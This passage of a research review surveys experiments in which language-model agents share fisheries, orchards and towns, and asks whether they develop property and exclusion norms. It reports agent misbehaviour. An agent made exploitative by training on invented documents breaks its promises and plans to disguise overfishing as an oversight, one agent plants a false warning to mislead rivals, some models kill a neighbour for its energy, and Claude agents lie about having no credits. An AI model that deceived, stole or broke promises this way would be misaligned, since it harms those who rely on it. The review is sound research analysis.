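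The best test for an exclusion norm would be to disarm the holder but not its neighbours and then, as Rachum and colleagues did, add untrained newcomers. If the neighbours fired at newcomers that entered the holder's corner, but tolerated them elsewhere and didn't go in to take the apples themselves, they would be defending the holder's claim. Learners that earn extra reward for punishing whatever the group punishes are the most likely to pass. Selfish learners might pass too, if each neighbour gained enough from keeping newcomers away from the corner next to its own.

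## Whether language-model agents preserve a shared resource

Language-model agents have two advantages over the learners in the commons game. They were trained on text about overfishing, and most experimenters let them talk to each other. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, the standard test of whether these advantages are enough to preserve a shared resource. In this simulation, five agents running on the same model fish in one lake.

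### The arithmetic of the lake

The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, each of the five agents privately chooses a catch, and the program carries out all the choices at once. It then reports each agent's catch, and the agents discuss the results in ordinary language. At the end of the month, the remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses. A run lasts at most 12 months.

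If the lake holds h tons and the agents take x tons in total, next month's stock is 2(h − x). The stock therefore shrinks if the agents take more than half of it. A full lake of 100 tons can supply 50 tons a month, or 10 tons for each of five agents.

If each agent took 12 tons instead, 40 tons would remain and grow to 80. After a second month at that rate, 20 tons would remain and grow to 40. In the third month, the agents would try to take 60 tons from a lake that held 40. They would catch 160 tons in all, compared with 600 if each took 10 tons a month for a year.

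Small excesses matter too, because the shortfall they leave doubles each month. Suppose one agent takes an extra ton in the first month and everyone then goes back to 10. The lake starts the next six months with 98, 96, 92, 84, 68 and 36 tons, so by the seventh month it can't supply the group's usual 50. The agent gains a ton immediately, while its fifth of the two tons missing the next month is only 0.4. So the group has to notice overfishing and make up for it, but each agent has a short-term reason to leave that to the others.

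### What talk and a hint achieved

Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models on the fishery and on two other scenarios with the same arithmetic, one about sheep on a pasture and one about factories on a river. GPT-4o did best, keeping the resource going for 12 months in 53 percent of runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 47 percent and GPT-4-turbo in 40 percent, while most models never did. The weaker ones typically ruined the resource in the first month, before they had a chance to talk.

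Discussion helped the better models conserve the resource. When Piatti and colleagues removed it, overuse rose by 22 percent. In separate test questions, where a model chose a catch on its own, no model picked a sustainable amount more than 30 percent of the time. The agents seem to have agreed on a restraint that they rarely showed when choosing alone.

Piatti and colleagues also tried the old test from moral philosophy of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. They added a sentence to each agent's memory warning that the stock would fall if everyone took more than a stated amount. The resource lasted four months longer on average. It isn't clear that the agents were reasoning morally, though, because the sentence also gave them the sustainable limit, and the models that were worse at calculating this limit also exhausted the resource sooner.

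These results are now out of date. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishery test, and a newer model, DeepSeek-V3, preserved the lake in every run without the hint. The small GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month without the hint, but with it lasted all 12 months and caught the maximum sustainable amount. Curvo and colleagues ran each setup only a few times, but preserving the lake no longer seems hard for a group of capable agents that can talk.

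### One agent that takes too much

A group that agrees on a limit still has to deal with an agent that ignores it. Piatti and colleagues gave four GPT-4o agents three months to settle down, then added a newcomer told to maximize its own profit without regard for the others. The share of runs that lasted 12 months fell from 53 to 33 percent. In one of the better runs, the newcomer took a large first catch, and the others then persuaded it to take less.

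Persuasion also worked on agents that overfished out of ignorance. Curvo and colleagues put one GPT-4o-mini agent in a group with four DeepSeek-V3 agents. It took too much in the first month but accepted a limit of 10 tons after another agent explained the problem, and the fish population survived. When three of the five agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, the fish ran out before any agent could explain the problem.

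A single agent that overfishes deliberately can stop a group from preserving a shared lake. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, trained copies of a model on invented documents that described users of AI as people who exploit others. They then placed one such copy among four ordinary ones, which could preserve the lake by themselves. None of the 15 groups reached the twelfth month, and the lakes lasted 3.7 months on average. When the fifth copy had instead read that users help others, 14 of 15 groups lasted the year.

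The exploitative agent took 23 tons on average in the first month. The others objected, and it promised to do better, but it caught more than it had promised in 82 percent of the months after a promise. In one run it privately planned to take 12 tons instead of 10 because it could pass off the difference as an oversight.

The four honest agents could complain or reduce their own catches, but they had no way to keep the fifth off the lake. Excluding it would have benefited them, because each could then have taken 12.5 tons a month indefinitely.

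### Six patches, five agents and a beam

In OpenHarvest, an orchard game that Guo and colleagues published in October 2026, agents can exclude one another with a zap that briefly freezes its target. They can't talk, and each sees only the part of the orchard around it. Guo and colleagues tested eight models, each in teams of five copies. Each team played five trials of up to 400 steps on the same map, and the agents could carry written lessons from one trial to the next.

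Every team exhausted the orchard in every trial, and most did so early and did not improve with practice. Teams running on Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model in the test, kept apples growing for much longer. After the first trial, one of these agents wrote that nobody should ever take the last three apples of a patch. But the orchard lasted longest in the second trial, and from the third trial on, almost all the Opus agents concluded that restraint was pointless. One wrote, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do". The prompt did not mention that these rivals were copies of the same model.

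Opus agents, the most restrained in the test, earned 13.5 points per trial, compared with 10.2 for GPT-6-Sol agents and between 8.3 and 9.3 for agents on the other six models. At least as much of this lead came from choosing when to pick apples as from conserving them. An apple's value depends on its colour and ripeness, and Opus agents averaged 0.84 points per apple, while GPT-6-Sol agents averaged 0.73. Dividing points per trial by points per apple gives about 16 apples for an Opus agent and about 14 for an agent on any other model.

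When Guo and colleagues put one Opus agent among four agents running on other models, its advantage disappeared. It noted that the others took most of the apples it left for regrowth, so it stopped leaving them and decided to eat faster. The standard economic argument for private property starts from the same problem but concludes that others should be excluded from the resource. The Opus agent could have tried to keep the others out of a patch, and with six patches for five agents, there were enough for each agent to have one.

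The agents used the beam. Guo and colleagues print what one GPT-6-Sol agent saw 40 steps into its first trial, by which time two others had already zapped it three times. The orchard therefore didn't die because the agents lacked a beam, but the beam may have been too weak to protect it. It reaches only two squares ahead and needs time to recharge. Apples also grow back slowly, so, as on Melting Pot's open map, a single hit saves very little unless the holder keeps firing. By the inequality for when defence is worthwhile, the agents may have been right to give up defending.

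The agents also had at most 2,000 steps to learn what the beam could do, far fewer than the learners in the commons game had. Guo and colleagues measured scores, inequality and how long the orchard lasted. An agent that spent a trial guarding one patch would not stand out in any of these measures.

Agents that can't talk need some other way to settle who gets what. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied two copies of one model that had to pick up different balls from a table without communicating. Calling one the leader and the other the follower did not help. With the randomness in their replies turned off, both chose the same ball, collided, revised their choices in the same way and collided again. The agents could see that their roles differed, which can settle who yields according to the convention view, but they had no shared idea of what the difference entitled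 either of them to.

Yuan and colleagues prompted agents to use the scene and their roles to work out which part of the task belonged to each of them. In GovSim without discussion, these agents had a total catch of 400, compared with 207 for agents that tried to predict one another. The roles determined each agent's share of the fish, and no agent lost access to the lake.

### Voting on how much to take

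Most agreements in GovSim are informal promises, but agents can also adopt explicit rules. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) designed a fishery in which agents vote on a norm every round. Nobody tells them how their effort translates into long-run income. Each agent must eat a fixed amount per round and starves if its savings run out. A run ends when the fish are gone or an agent starves.

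The agents can learn from one another through social learning, in which they see how much some of the others have earned and can imitate the successful ones. They also vote on norms. Each agent proposes one in a sentence or so, and the program announces the winner to everybody. Agents can also give up some of their earnings to punish one another, which often backfires among language models.

Gupta and colleagues removed each channel in turn, using three models and runs of up to 50 rounds:

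| What agents could do | Average rounds survived |
|---|---|
| Neither imitate nor vote | 16 |
| Imitate only | 18 |
| Vote only | 27 |
| Both | 23 |

The last figure can be calculated from the other three and the overall average of 21. Voting helped, but adding imitation seems to have made things worse. Gupta and colleagues suggest that agents copy whoever is currently doing well, which in a fishery may be whoever is overfishing. The benefit of voting also depended on the model. With voting alone, GPT-4o groups lasted about 17 rounds and the other two models' groups lasted about 32.

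Agents that copy short-term success will tend to abandon a rule about restraint, because the rule looks unprofitable for a while even when it is good for everyone. A supporter of the convention view might have expected imitation to help more, since conventions are supposed to spread because people see that they work.

The norms in this fishery govern how agents fish and do not bar any agent from fishing. Gupta and colleagues define the group norm as a limit on each agent's harvest, and they gave the agents slogans as starting beliefs, such as preserving the lake for future generations.

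### Voting on who may stay

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) uses GovSim-SelfGovern, a version of GovSim in which agents write laws as short computer programs. A law can limit catches, impose penalties, move fish between accounts or expel a member. The software tests each proposal on a copy of the world and shows the voters a preview of its effects. If a majority approves, the law runs automatically in every later round.

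Each agent needs 7 tons a month to avoid starving, so five agents need 35. Rehm compared three lakes:

- Under abundance, the lake can supply 50 tons a month.
- Under duress, the supply gradually falls to 32.5 tons. Five agents can just survive if they save enough in the early months.
- Under fatal scarcity, it falls to 28 tons, exactly enough for four.

A run succeeds if it lasts all 12 months and nobody starves. Rehm calls this intact survival, although a group that has expelled a member can still qualify. Under abundance, self-government raised the success rate from 52.5 to 75 percent across 40 runs with eight models. That gain could be luck, because it is not statistically significant after Rehm corrects for making six such comparisons. Under duress the rate stayed at 5 percent, and under fatal scarcity it rose from zero to 2.5 percent, or one run.

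The agents did think of expulsion. They made 2,171 proposals across the three lakes:

| Kind of law | Share of proposals | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on catches | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare payments | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Expulsion, with the preview naming who would go | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Expulsion, with nobody leaving yet in the preview | 4.5% | 7.1% |

Many of the proposed expulsion laws would have removed more agents than the lake required. Under fatal scarcity, 91 of the 118 proposals that named someone would have removed at least two agents at once, and only one of these 91 passed. Agents voted yes 6 percent of the time when they would have been expelled and only 18 percent of the time when they would have stayed, even though expelling the others would have left them more fish.

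To find out what influenced these votes, Rehm had agents vote repeatedly on one fixed law that expelled a named agent. Agents accepted their own expulsion in 4 percent of votes under abundance, 8 percent under duress and 34 percent under fatal scarcity. Adding one sentence could outweigh the effect of scarcity. Under fatal scarcity, a sentence reminding agents of their duty to the community raised the figure to 91 percent, and one advising them to look after their own interests lowered it to 2.5 percent.

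The reminder about duty raised votes to expel another agent by only 6 points, and the advice about self-interest raised them by 13. A note that the expelled agent would not survive lowered them by 10 points, while a note that expulsion required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning lowered them by 28. The votes therefore depended more on whether the group had followed a fair procedure than on whether the expelled agent would die. This sensitivity to procedure probably comes from human writing about law.

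Timing mattered even more. Rehm took a law from one of the runs and varied only when it would expel an agent. The law received 8 percent of votes when the preview showed a named agent leaving at once, and 55 percent when the expulsion would come only in some later crisis. Two thirds of the agents voting on the delayed version mentioned the expulsion in their reasons, so they had not overlooked it.

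Support was still just 15 percent when the preview showed only that one unnamed agent would leave immediately, so most of the effect came from the delay rather than from a preference for impersonal rules. Such a preference would be encouraging for exclusion norms.

Two changes did help under fatal scarcity, each raising the success rate to 27.5 percent. When Rehm let the agents reason at length before proposing and voting, all 11 successful groups had expelled someone. When Rehm instead gave the community a reserve of 100 tons at the start, agents almost stopped proposing expulsions, and ten of the 11 successful groups kept all five members. Even at its worst, the lake yields 7 tons a month less than five agents need, so the reserve could cover the gap for 14 months. These agents turned to exclusion when they had no other way to cover the shortfall.

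### A right to take what is left

In Borah's *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), one agent has more power than the rest from the start. Four agents share a pool of 120 dollars, and whatever they leave doubles each round, up to a maximum of 120. Three of them, the peasants, first take up to 30 dollars each. The fourth, the king, then sees what they took and may take everything left. In a milder version, a boss replaces the king and also moves last, but can take no more than 30 dollars. Borah adapted the game from an experiment in which people played a single round.

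An agent's payoff in each round is a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves in the pool. Suppose the peasants take 15 dollars each, which leaves 75 in the pool. A king that also takes 15 gets 5 + 15 = 20 that round, and the pool recovers fully. A king that takes all 75 gets 25, and the pool never recovers. Over 12 rounds, the moderate king earns 240 and the greedy one 25. A selfish king that faces moderate peasants should therefore preserve the pool until the last round and then empty it.

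In the runs that Borah illustrates, kings running on GPT-4o and o3 did roughly that, but most others did not. Across eleven models, the average survival rate was about a third lower with a boss than among equals, 73 percent lower with a king, and 87 percent lower with a king who could also lie to the peasants about the size of the pool. Kings running on GPT-4o-mini took 96 percent of what was left and destroyed the pool in the first round, although the same model had preserved it in every run among equals.

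This looks like the reverse of the commons game, where the single armed agent could keep others out and conserved its corner. The king can take as much as it likes but can't stop anyone else from taking, and because the peasants move first, they get first pick of whatever the king saves. An agent therefore has much less reason to conserve when it can take everything than when it can keep others out.

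That difference can't be the whole explanation, because a king would still have gained by taking less when the peasants took moderate amounts. Many of these kings were short-sighted, and an agent that takes 96 percent of a pool on the first day might also overharvest a private orchard.

### How much, and who

Limits on how much each agent may take depend on separate limits on who may take. A limit of 10 tons a month each preserves the lake for five agents. If a sixth arrives and all six keep to the limit, the group takes 60 tons a month and the lake fails in the third month, just as it did when five agents took 12 each. In the original GovSim, the program fixes the number of agents at five, so the experimenters decide who may fish before the agents negotiate how much each may take.

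Excluding some agents doesn't remove the need for a catch limit. If five agents catch 60 tons in total and expel one, the remaining four can bring the total back to 60 by catching 15 tons each. Maine's lobster gangs decide who may fish in their waters, but they still have to keep their own members from overfishing.

Whether language-model agents propose rules about who does what also depends on how the scenario is described. Curvo and colleagues rewrote the fishery as a shared house where rubbish piles up, keeping the underlying mathematics the same. The agents discussed taking turns, which they never did in the fishing version. Curvo and colleagues suggest that the idea comes from how people share household chores. If so, the models choose a kind of rule partly by drawing on what people do in similar situations, which would also explain why they propose quotas for a lake.

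An expulsion law comes closer to property than a quota does, because it separates those who may use the lake from those who may not. But the members still hold the whole lake in common. The program also prevents expelled agents from returning to fish, so the experiment can't show whether they would stay away by choice, or whether the remaining members would object if they came back.

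## Whether language-model agents claim territory, and where the claims come from

In some simulations, language-model agents can claim a place of their own, and they occasionally do. Four steps into one run of *TerraLingua*, an agent left a note on the ground that read, "This area is under my control. trespassers will be dealt with." In GovSim's fishery, by contrast, the agents share one lake, even after they expel a member.

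None of the actions available to that agent refers to land. The agent had also taken at most five turns, so it can hardly have learned from experience that holding ground is beneficial. A reinforcement learner needs thousands of rounds to learn even to guard a corner.

### Notes on the ground

A run of *TerraLingua* starts with 20 agents on a 50-by-50 grid. The edges join up, so an agent that walks off the right side comes back on the left. Each agent begins with 50 units of energy, loses one per step and gains more by stepping onto food. It dies when its energy runs out or after 100 steps. An agent with enough energy can produce offspring. A run ends after 3,000 steps, or earlier if all the agents die.

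Agents can give energy to a neighbour or take it without asking. They can also write notes that stay on the grid after their authors die, and later agents can read, edit or destroy them. In the standard version, an agent sees only the current step and a short memory it writes for itself, so the notes record much of a group's history.

All the agents ran on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open-weight model far weaker than the best models of late 2026. In most versions, each agent had personality scores, including one for dominance, and its offspring inherited them with random changes. The researchers chose these traits partly to offset the models' tendency to cooperate. Some agents therefore started with an instruction to be assertive and controlling.

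The researchers ran each of eight versions of the world five times. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the logs and attached labels from a fixed list, including "territoriality" for defending or patrolling a specific area. That label was rare everywhere and most common where food was plentiful, at 0.055 labels per agent. The same version had the most clashes between rival claims to an area, at 0.233 per community (a set of agents that software grouped together because they interacted a lot).

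According to the theory of economic defendability, guarding plentiful food should be pointless. But this version also differed from the standard one by spreading food evenly across the map instead of in patches and letting agents look back over their last 20 steps. Longer memory alone can't explain the result, because agents were less territorial in another version that combined it with scarce food. Nobody tested plentiful food with short memory, so plentiful food and longer memory may have produced the result together.

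The agents may also have been defending something other than food. Much of the aggression consisted of taking energy from other agents, and well-fed neighbours have more energy to take. One agent announced that it had taken 20 units from another and was "continuing to assert dominance in the area".

The labels are uncertain evidence. The agents broadcast their intentions, and an agent that writes threats may look territorial to a language model even if no other agent stays away. An agent can meet the label's definition even if trespassers don't leave, or don't return once it stops defending.

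Some of the notes also make more sense as imitation than as strategy. In one, an agent proposed reducing crowding by assigning agents to northern, eastern, southern and western zones, and gave coordinates for each. But agents see positions relative to themselves, so the northern zone was a different area for each reader and moved whenever that reader did. The plan could not have divided the map, although it sounds like a sensible human proposal.

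Another agent used a subtler way to exclude others. It left a note warning that the south had little food, and explained in its private reasoning that the note was false and would leave it "a clear path". The agent claimed no right to the south and threatened nobody, but it expected the note to keep others from taking food there.

### Attack when food runs out

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put agents in a similar world modelled on Sugarscape, a classic foraging simulation. Moving uses 2 units of energy and standing still uses 1. Agents can share energy or attack each other, and an attack kills the target and transfers the target's energy to the attacker. The prompt describes these actions but sets no goal, not even survival.

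In the harshest test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units each and no food anywhere. Each could last 20 steps by standing still. Killing the other immediately would add at most 20 more.

GPT-4o attacked in 83 percent of trials and the two Gemini 2.5 models in 50 percent. The other five models, including both Claude models, never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83 percent of trials. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests there may have been only six trials per model.

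When the researchers switched to a "game" version of the prompt but kept the energy at stake the same, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell to zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro still attacked half the time. For at least some models, then, the prompt's framing mattered about as much as the danger of starving.

Neither agent held any ground, so these attacks were robbery rather than defence. In a larger world with two rich food patches, Masumori and Ikegami did see agents separate in space as they gathered around the patches. At times the agents near one patch moved together while those near the other did not. Masumori and Ikegami interpret this as the formation of distinct social groups, but two patches of food would draw any foragers apart. GPT-4.1-mini agents settled on the patches once they had plenty of energy, and they were not among the models that attacked others,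 so their patches were home ranges rather than territories.

### A law against theft and a tool for it

The town simulated in *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) already has a ledger that records what each agent owns. Agents start with three credits and need credits to recharge their energy, without which they die. They can earn more by presenting their achievements to the others, who vote on the award. They can also use one of about 120 tools to steal up to ten credits from anyone nearby. The tool's description includes a warning that this is a crime and that witnesses will know who did it. Akkil and colleagues included such tools to create moral dilemmas.

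They ran five copies of the town for 15 days, with ten agents in each. The rules and roles were the same in all five, and only the models differed:

| Model running the agents | Alive at the end | Punches, thefts and arson | Self-government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 332 votes, 98% in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Rose throughout | Moderate |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead within four days) | Rose very fast | A few proposals |
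| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few | No votes |
| All four models | 3 | Rose fast, then levelled off | The most votes, often divided |

The results come from one run per town, though repeated runs followed the same broad pattern. Most of the models were cheaper versions, not each company's best.

The designers wrote property into this town's ledger and criminal law, so it doesn't emerge among the agents. They also encouraged some agents to break the law. The role description for the "intelligence specialist" advises it to take what it can, and the "conflict mediator" is supposed to manufacture conflict. The experiment therefore measures whether a model obeys a stated ownership rule when it might gain by breaking it.

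The Claude agents obeyed the rule against theft, but they sometimes made false claims to get credits from others, which the rules did not count as theft. Akkil and colleagues checked the agents' pleas for help against the ledger. In the Claude town, they confirmed 18 cases in which an agent asked others for credits while falsely claiming to have none, more than in any other town.

Agents' obedience also varied with their neighbours. Crimes made up 4.6 percent of Grok agents' actions in an all-Grok town, but only 0.4 percent in the mixed town. One Claude agent committed no crimes in the all-Claude town. In the mixed town, a Gemini agent twice burned down its home and twice burned the public library. The Claude agent then threatened the Gemini agent and stole from it twice.

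The agent whose home was burned also mentioned the library in its complaint. It may have been expressing disapproval on behalf of the town, but it also had its own reasons for revenge. In the Grok town, the victim of a theft publicly demanded double repayment, a penalty found in many human legal codes but not in the town's starting constitution.

### Ground divided by a program

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, each language model writes a program for Gathering, the apple game with a beam, instead of playing the game itself. All ten agents run that program. After each test the model receives its code and the results, and it can revise the program up to three times. In some runs the results include only the average reward per agent, while other runs add the four social outcome metrics.

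The peaceful program that divides the map by nearest agent came from a run with the fuller feedback. At every step it does the following:

1. It assigns each active agent's square to that agent, at distance zero.
2. It spreads outwards from all the agents at once, one step at a time and around walls, and assigns each open square to the agent that reaches it soonest. The agent with the lower number wins a tie.
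3. It sends each agent to the nearest apple on its own ground.
4. If an agent's ground has no apples, it sends the agent to wait where one will grow back. Only an agent without such a spot goes elsewhere.

Suppose that agent 1 stands at one end of a corridor of seven squares and agent 2 at the other. Agent 1 gets squares 1 to 4, including the middle square, which is equally close to both agents. If agent 1 walks to square 3 while agent 2 stays put, it gets squares 1 to 5. An agent can therefore enlarge its territory just by walking towards its neighbour.

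The game has about 120 places where apples grow, and each apple returns after 25 steps, so the agents can collect at most about 4.8 apples per step between them. The average results were:

| Program | Apples per step | Equality |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written: walk to the nearest apple | 1.29 | 0.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, first attempt | 1.85 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, revised using reward only | 3.47 | 0.72 |
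| Claude Sonnet 4.6, revised using all metrics | 3.53 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, first attempt | 3.71 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, revised using reward only | 4.58 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, revised using all metrics | 4.59 | 0.97 |

Gemini's revised programs reached about 96 percent of the maximum. In the hand-written program, by contrast, agents with the same nearest apple all chase it, and only one gets it.

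A program from a reward-only run instead divided the map into ten vertical strips, each 3.8 squares wide, and gave one to each agent for the whole round. These fixed strips look more like property than the shifting zones do, but agents also fired at close rivals, chased wounded ones, and fled when one more hit would remove them. The paper argues that the fighting wasted actions. If so, the waste doesn't appear in Gemini's averages, which are nearly the same for both kinds of feedback.

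Both maps reflect central planning rather than a settlement among rivals. The model writes one program for all ten agents to run, with instructions to raise their average reward. The program has access to the whole map, including every agent and apple, so it works like a dispatcher who assigns streets to ten delivery vans. The vans stay out of one another's streets, but no driver has agreed to anything or given up a chance to gain at another's expense.

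*Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026), a follow-up by the same researcher, accepts that when one program controls every agent, the dilemma becomes a scheduling problem, and cooperation no longer has to survive each agent's self-interest. In this study, a second AI agent redesigned the prompts and tools of the model that writes the programs. It too added nearest-agent territories, this time taking account of when each apple would return. The division evidently suits the game, for reasons that have more to do with apples and walking distances than with ownership.

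An experimenter could test whether the borders would survive among rivals by replacing one of the ten agents with a raider that ignores borders and uses its beam. In Gemini's best runs, each agent collects about 459 apples per round. If the raider collects more than that, an agent does better by ignoring the borders. The raider would probably succeed against the peaceful program, which never shoots back.

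### How models judge other people's disputes

Agents that never fight over territory might still share ideas about who owns what. Xiao and colleagues compared these ideas in people and language models using 42 short disputes, such as whether a woven rabbit belongs to the person who made it or the person whose grass was used, and a similar case about a necklace made from another person's gold. For each dispute, 108 people recruited in China and 24 model configurations divided 100 points among the claimants according to how strongly the object belonged to each. Each model configuration answered every dispute five times.

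The distance between two answers is the share of the points that would have to move to make them identical:

d = ½ × (total of the differences between the two answers, claimant by claimant)

If one respondent divides the points 70–30 and another 40–60, the distance between their answers is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3, and the similarity is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The average similarity over all the disputes was 0.698 between a person and a model, 0.700 between two people and 0.829 between two models.

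A model comes about as close to a typical person as another person does. But this comparison makes models look closer to people than they are, because models divide the points more evenly. On a scale from 0 (all points to one claimant) to 1 (equal shares), models averaged 0.79 and people 0.51. If one person gives everything to the finder and another gives everything to the landowner, their similarity is zero, while a model that splits the points equally has a similarity of 0.5 to both without sharing either view.

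In one dispute, a person uncovers a piece of amber on a beach, but a wave carries it off before they can pick it up, and another person later finds and takes it. People tended to give all 100 points to the person who took it. The models formed two groups, centred on 40 and 70 points for that person, so both groups gave a substantial share to the person who uncovered the amber but never held it.

Models also reacted differently from people when the circumstances changed. People gave the maker a share 43 points smaller for the gold necklace than for the grass rabbit, while models reduced it by 21 points. When others publicly recognised a later holder as the owner, models gave that holder about 16 points more than in comparable disputes without such recognition, while people gave about 4 points less. Models have picked up the considerations that people use, but they weigh them differently. Part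 of the gap could be cultural, since all the people were recruited in one country.

Agents can also judge a dispute much more easily than they can stay out of one. Some agents in Emergence World stole even though they had read in their prompts that theft was illegal.

### Whether a frozen model has anything at stake

The convention view explains respect for property by what people stand to lose. In *Same Method, Different Task*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) argue that language models have nothing to lose in this sense. A model learns mainly by predicting text, and it can predict how a quarrel will end without gaining or losing anything from the quarrel. Its weights also stay frozen during an experiment, so an agent's loss of territory does not change the model, whereas a reinforcement learner's policy changes slightly after a round in which it loses its apples.

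Downes and colleagues tested how consequences affect agents' behavior. Over eight periods, 540 agents in groups of four drew from a stock described as shared. In one version, each agent started with a reserve of 50 units, lost 20 per period and dropped out if the reserve reached zero. To last all eight periods, it needed to take about 13.75 units per period, since 50 + 8 × 13.75 = 160, the total it would lose.

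Between 22 and 32 percent of the agents in that version went bankrupt, depending on the model. The program granted every request in full, so they could have avoided bankruptcy by taking more, and this would not have harmed other agents. The agents seem to have followed the story of a threatened commons even when restraint bankrupted them.

Downes and colleagues admit that this design flaw also limits the experiment. The agents had no real conflict of interest, so none could free-ride, and the absence of free-riders means little. When asked how much they would take if others took little, Llama and Nova agents with a reserve named amounts close to what they needed to survive, which were smaller than the amounts named by agents without a reserve. The reserve didn't change Claude's answers.

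The argument about stakes is a stronger reason not to treat these agents as Hume's self-interested founders of society than it is to think that experience has no effect on how they act. OpenHarvest agents became greedier after reading their own notes from earlier trials. In TerraLingua, notes outlive the agents that write them, so a group could build up a convention in such records even though the underlying model never changes. Developers also now train many models with reinforcement learning on practical tasks, which rewards results, though rarely success in holding something against a rival.

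### Repetition or reasoning

Language-model agents may claim territory and respect others' claims because people do so in the text the agents learned from. Or they may work out from the situation itself why excluding others benefits them. Both could be true of the same agent, since the text also includes plenty of reasoning about incentives.

Repetition better explains the claims themselves. The agent that warned off trespassers had had little time to learn whether anyone was coming. The note about the four zones copied the form of a land division that couldn't work on that grid. Territoriality was most common where food was easiest to find. Changing the framing stopped most of GPT-4o's attacks, even though the incentives stayed the same.

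Reasoning better explains the program for Gathering. Dividing a map by nearest agent is a standard technique, so the model didn't have to invent it, but it did have to work out that it suited the game. The scores improved as the models revised their code, and the final programs came close to the physical limit. The false warning about the south also fits the situation too closely to be mere habit. But neither case involves respect for anyone's claim. The evidence for reasoning comes from decisions about where to move and whom to mislead, and the models use the language of ownership mainly where people would.

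Emergence World suggests that human text alone doesn't determine how agents behave. All four models were presumably trained on a vast amount of text about theft, yet one town had no crime and another destroyed itself in four days. Much of the difference must come from what else each company did, such as training its model to be helpful and harmless, which instills human values more deliberately than the text does.

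### Experiments that would separate them

A good first experiment would use an unfamiliar resource, such as a crystal that grows only where several different agents have recently walked. An agent that keeps everyone else out of a patch would get 20 crystals, while three agents that share it would get 30 each. The experimenter would describe the resource to some groups as crystals and to others as a vegetable plot, with the same payoffs, and would also run both versions with payoffs that reward guarding. Agents that reason should follow the payoffs under either description, while agents that repeat human norms should fence off the vegetables even when sharing yields more.

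The change of wording could have a large effect, as it did when Curvo and colleagues retold the fishery as a shared house.

Checking whether groups of agents ever adopt the reverse rule, in which the newcomer gets the resource and the holder gives way, would test the norm more directly. In the simple hawk-dove game, groups that reason only from the payoffs should settle on this rule about as often as on the rule that the holder keeps the resource. If the two rules were equally likely, the chance that ten separate groups would all favor the holder would be one in 1,024.

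Even then, the agents might have reasoned that their partners had been trained on the same text and would expect the holder to win. To check this, the experimenter could call the two roles "red" and "green" and remove every hint of who came first. If the groups then split evenly over which role wins, the earlier agreement came from the human idea of possession rather than the payoffs. The experimenter could also place an agent among others that already follow the newcomer's rule and count the fights before it adopts that rule. An agent that learns the holder's rule in two fights but takes 20 to learn the newcomer's rule started with a strong expectation that the holder wins.

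Comparing a model before and after its training for helpfulness would show which stage produces the restraint. Downes and colleagues cite a result in which Llama-3-8B tended to cooperate more before that training than after it. The result covers only one pair of models and one game, and it may not extend to respect for other agents' territory. The comparison is also awkward to run, because a model without that training tends to continue a text instead of following instructions, so the experimenter has to show it examples of play. Those examples would have to leave out disputes over possession, or they would teach the model the behaviour being tested.

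Experimenters could also change the training text. They could use Kumar and colleagues' method to train copies of a model on invented documents about a society in which land always belongs to the latest arrival, and then put the copies in an orchard where giving up a patch means losing its future harvest. Copies that gave up their patches to newcomers would be following the documents against their own interest.

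Finally, a researcher could give the model the stake it lacks by training it further, with the apples its agents collect as the reward. Threats that keep nobody away should then become rarer, and claims that protect a harvest should become more common. If agents still respected their neighbours' patches after long training in which raiding was safe and profitable, self-interest could not explain it.
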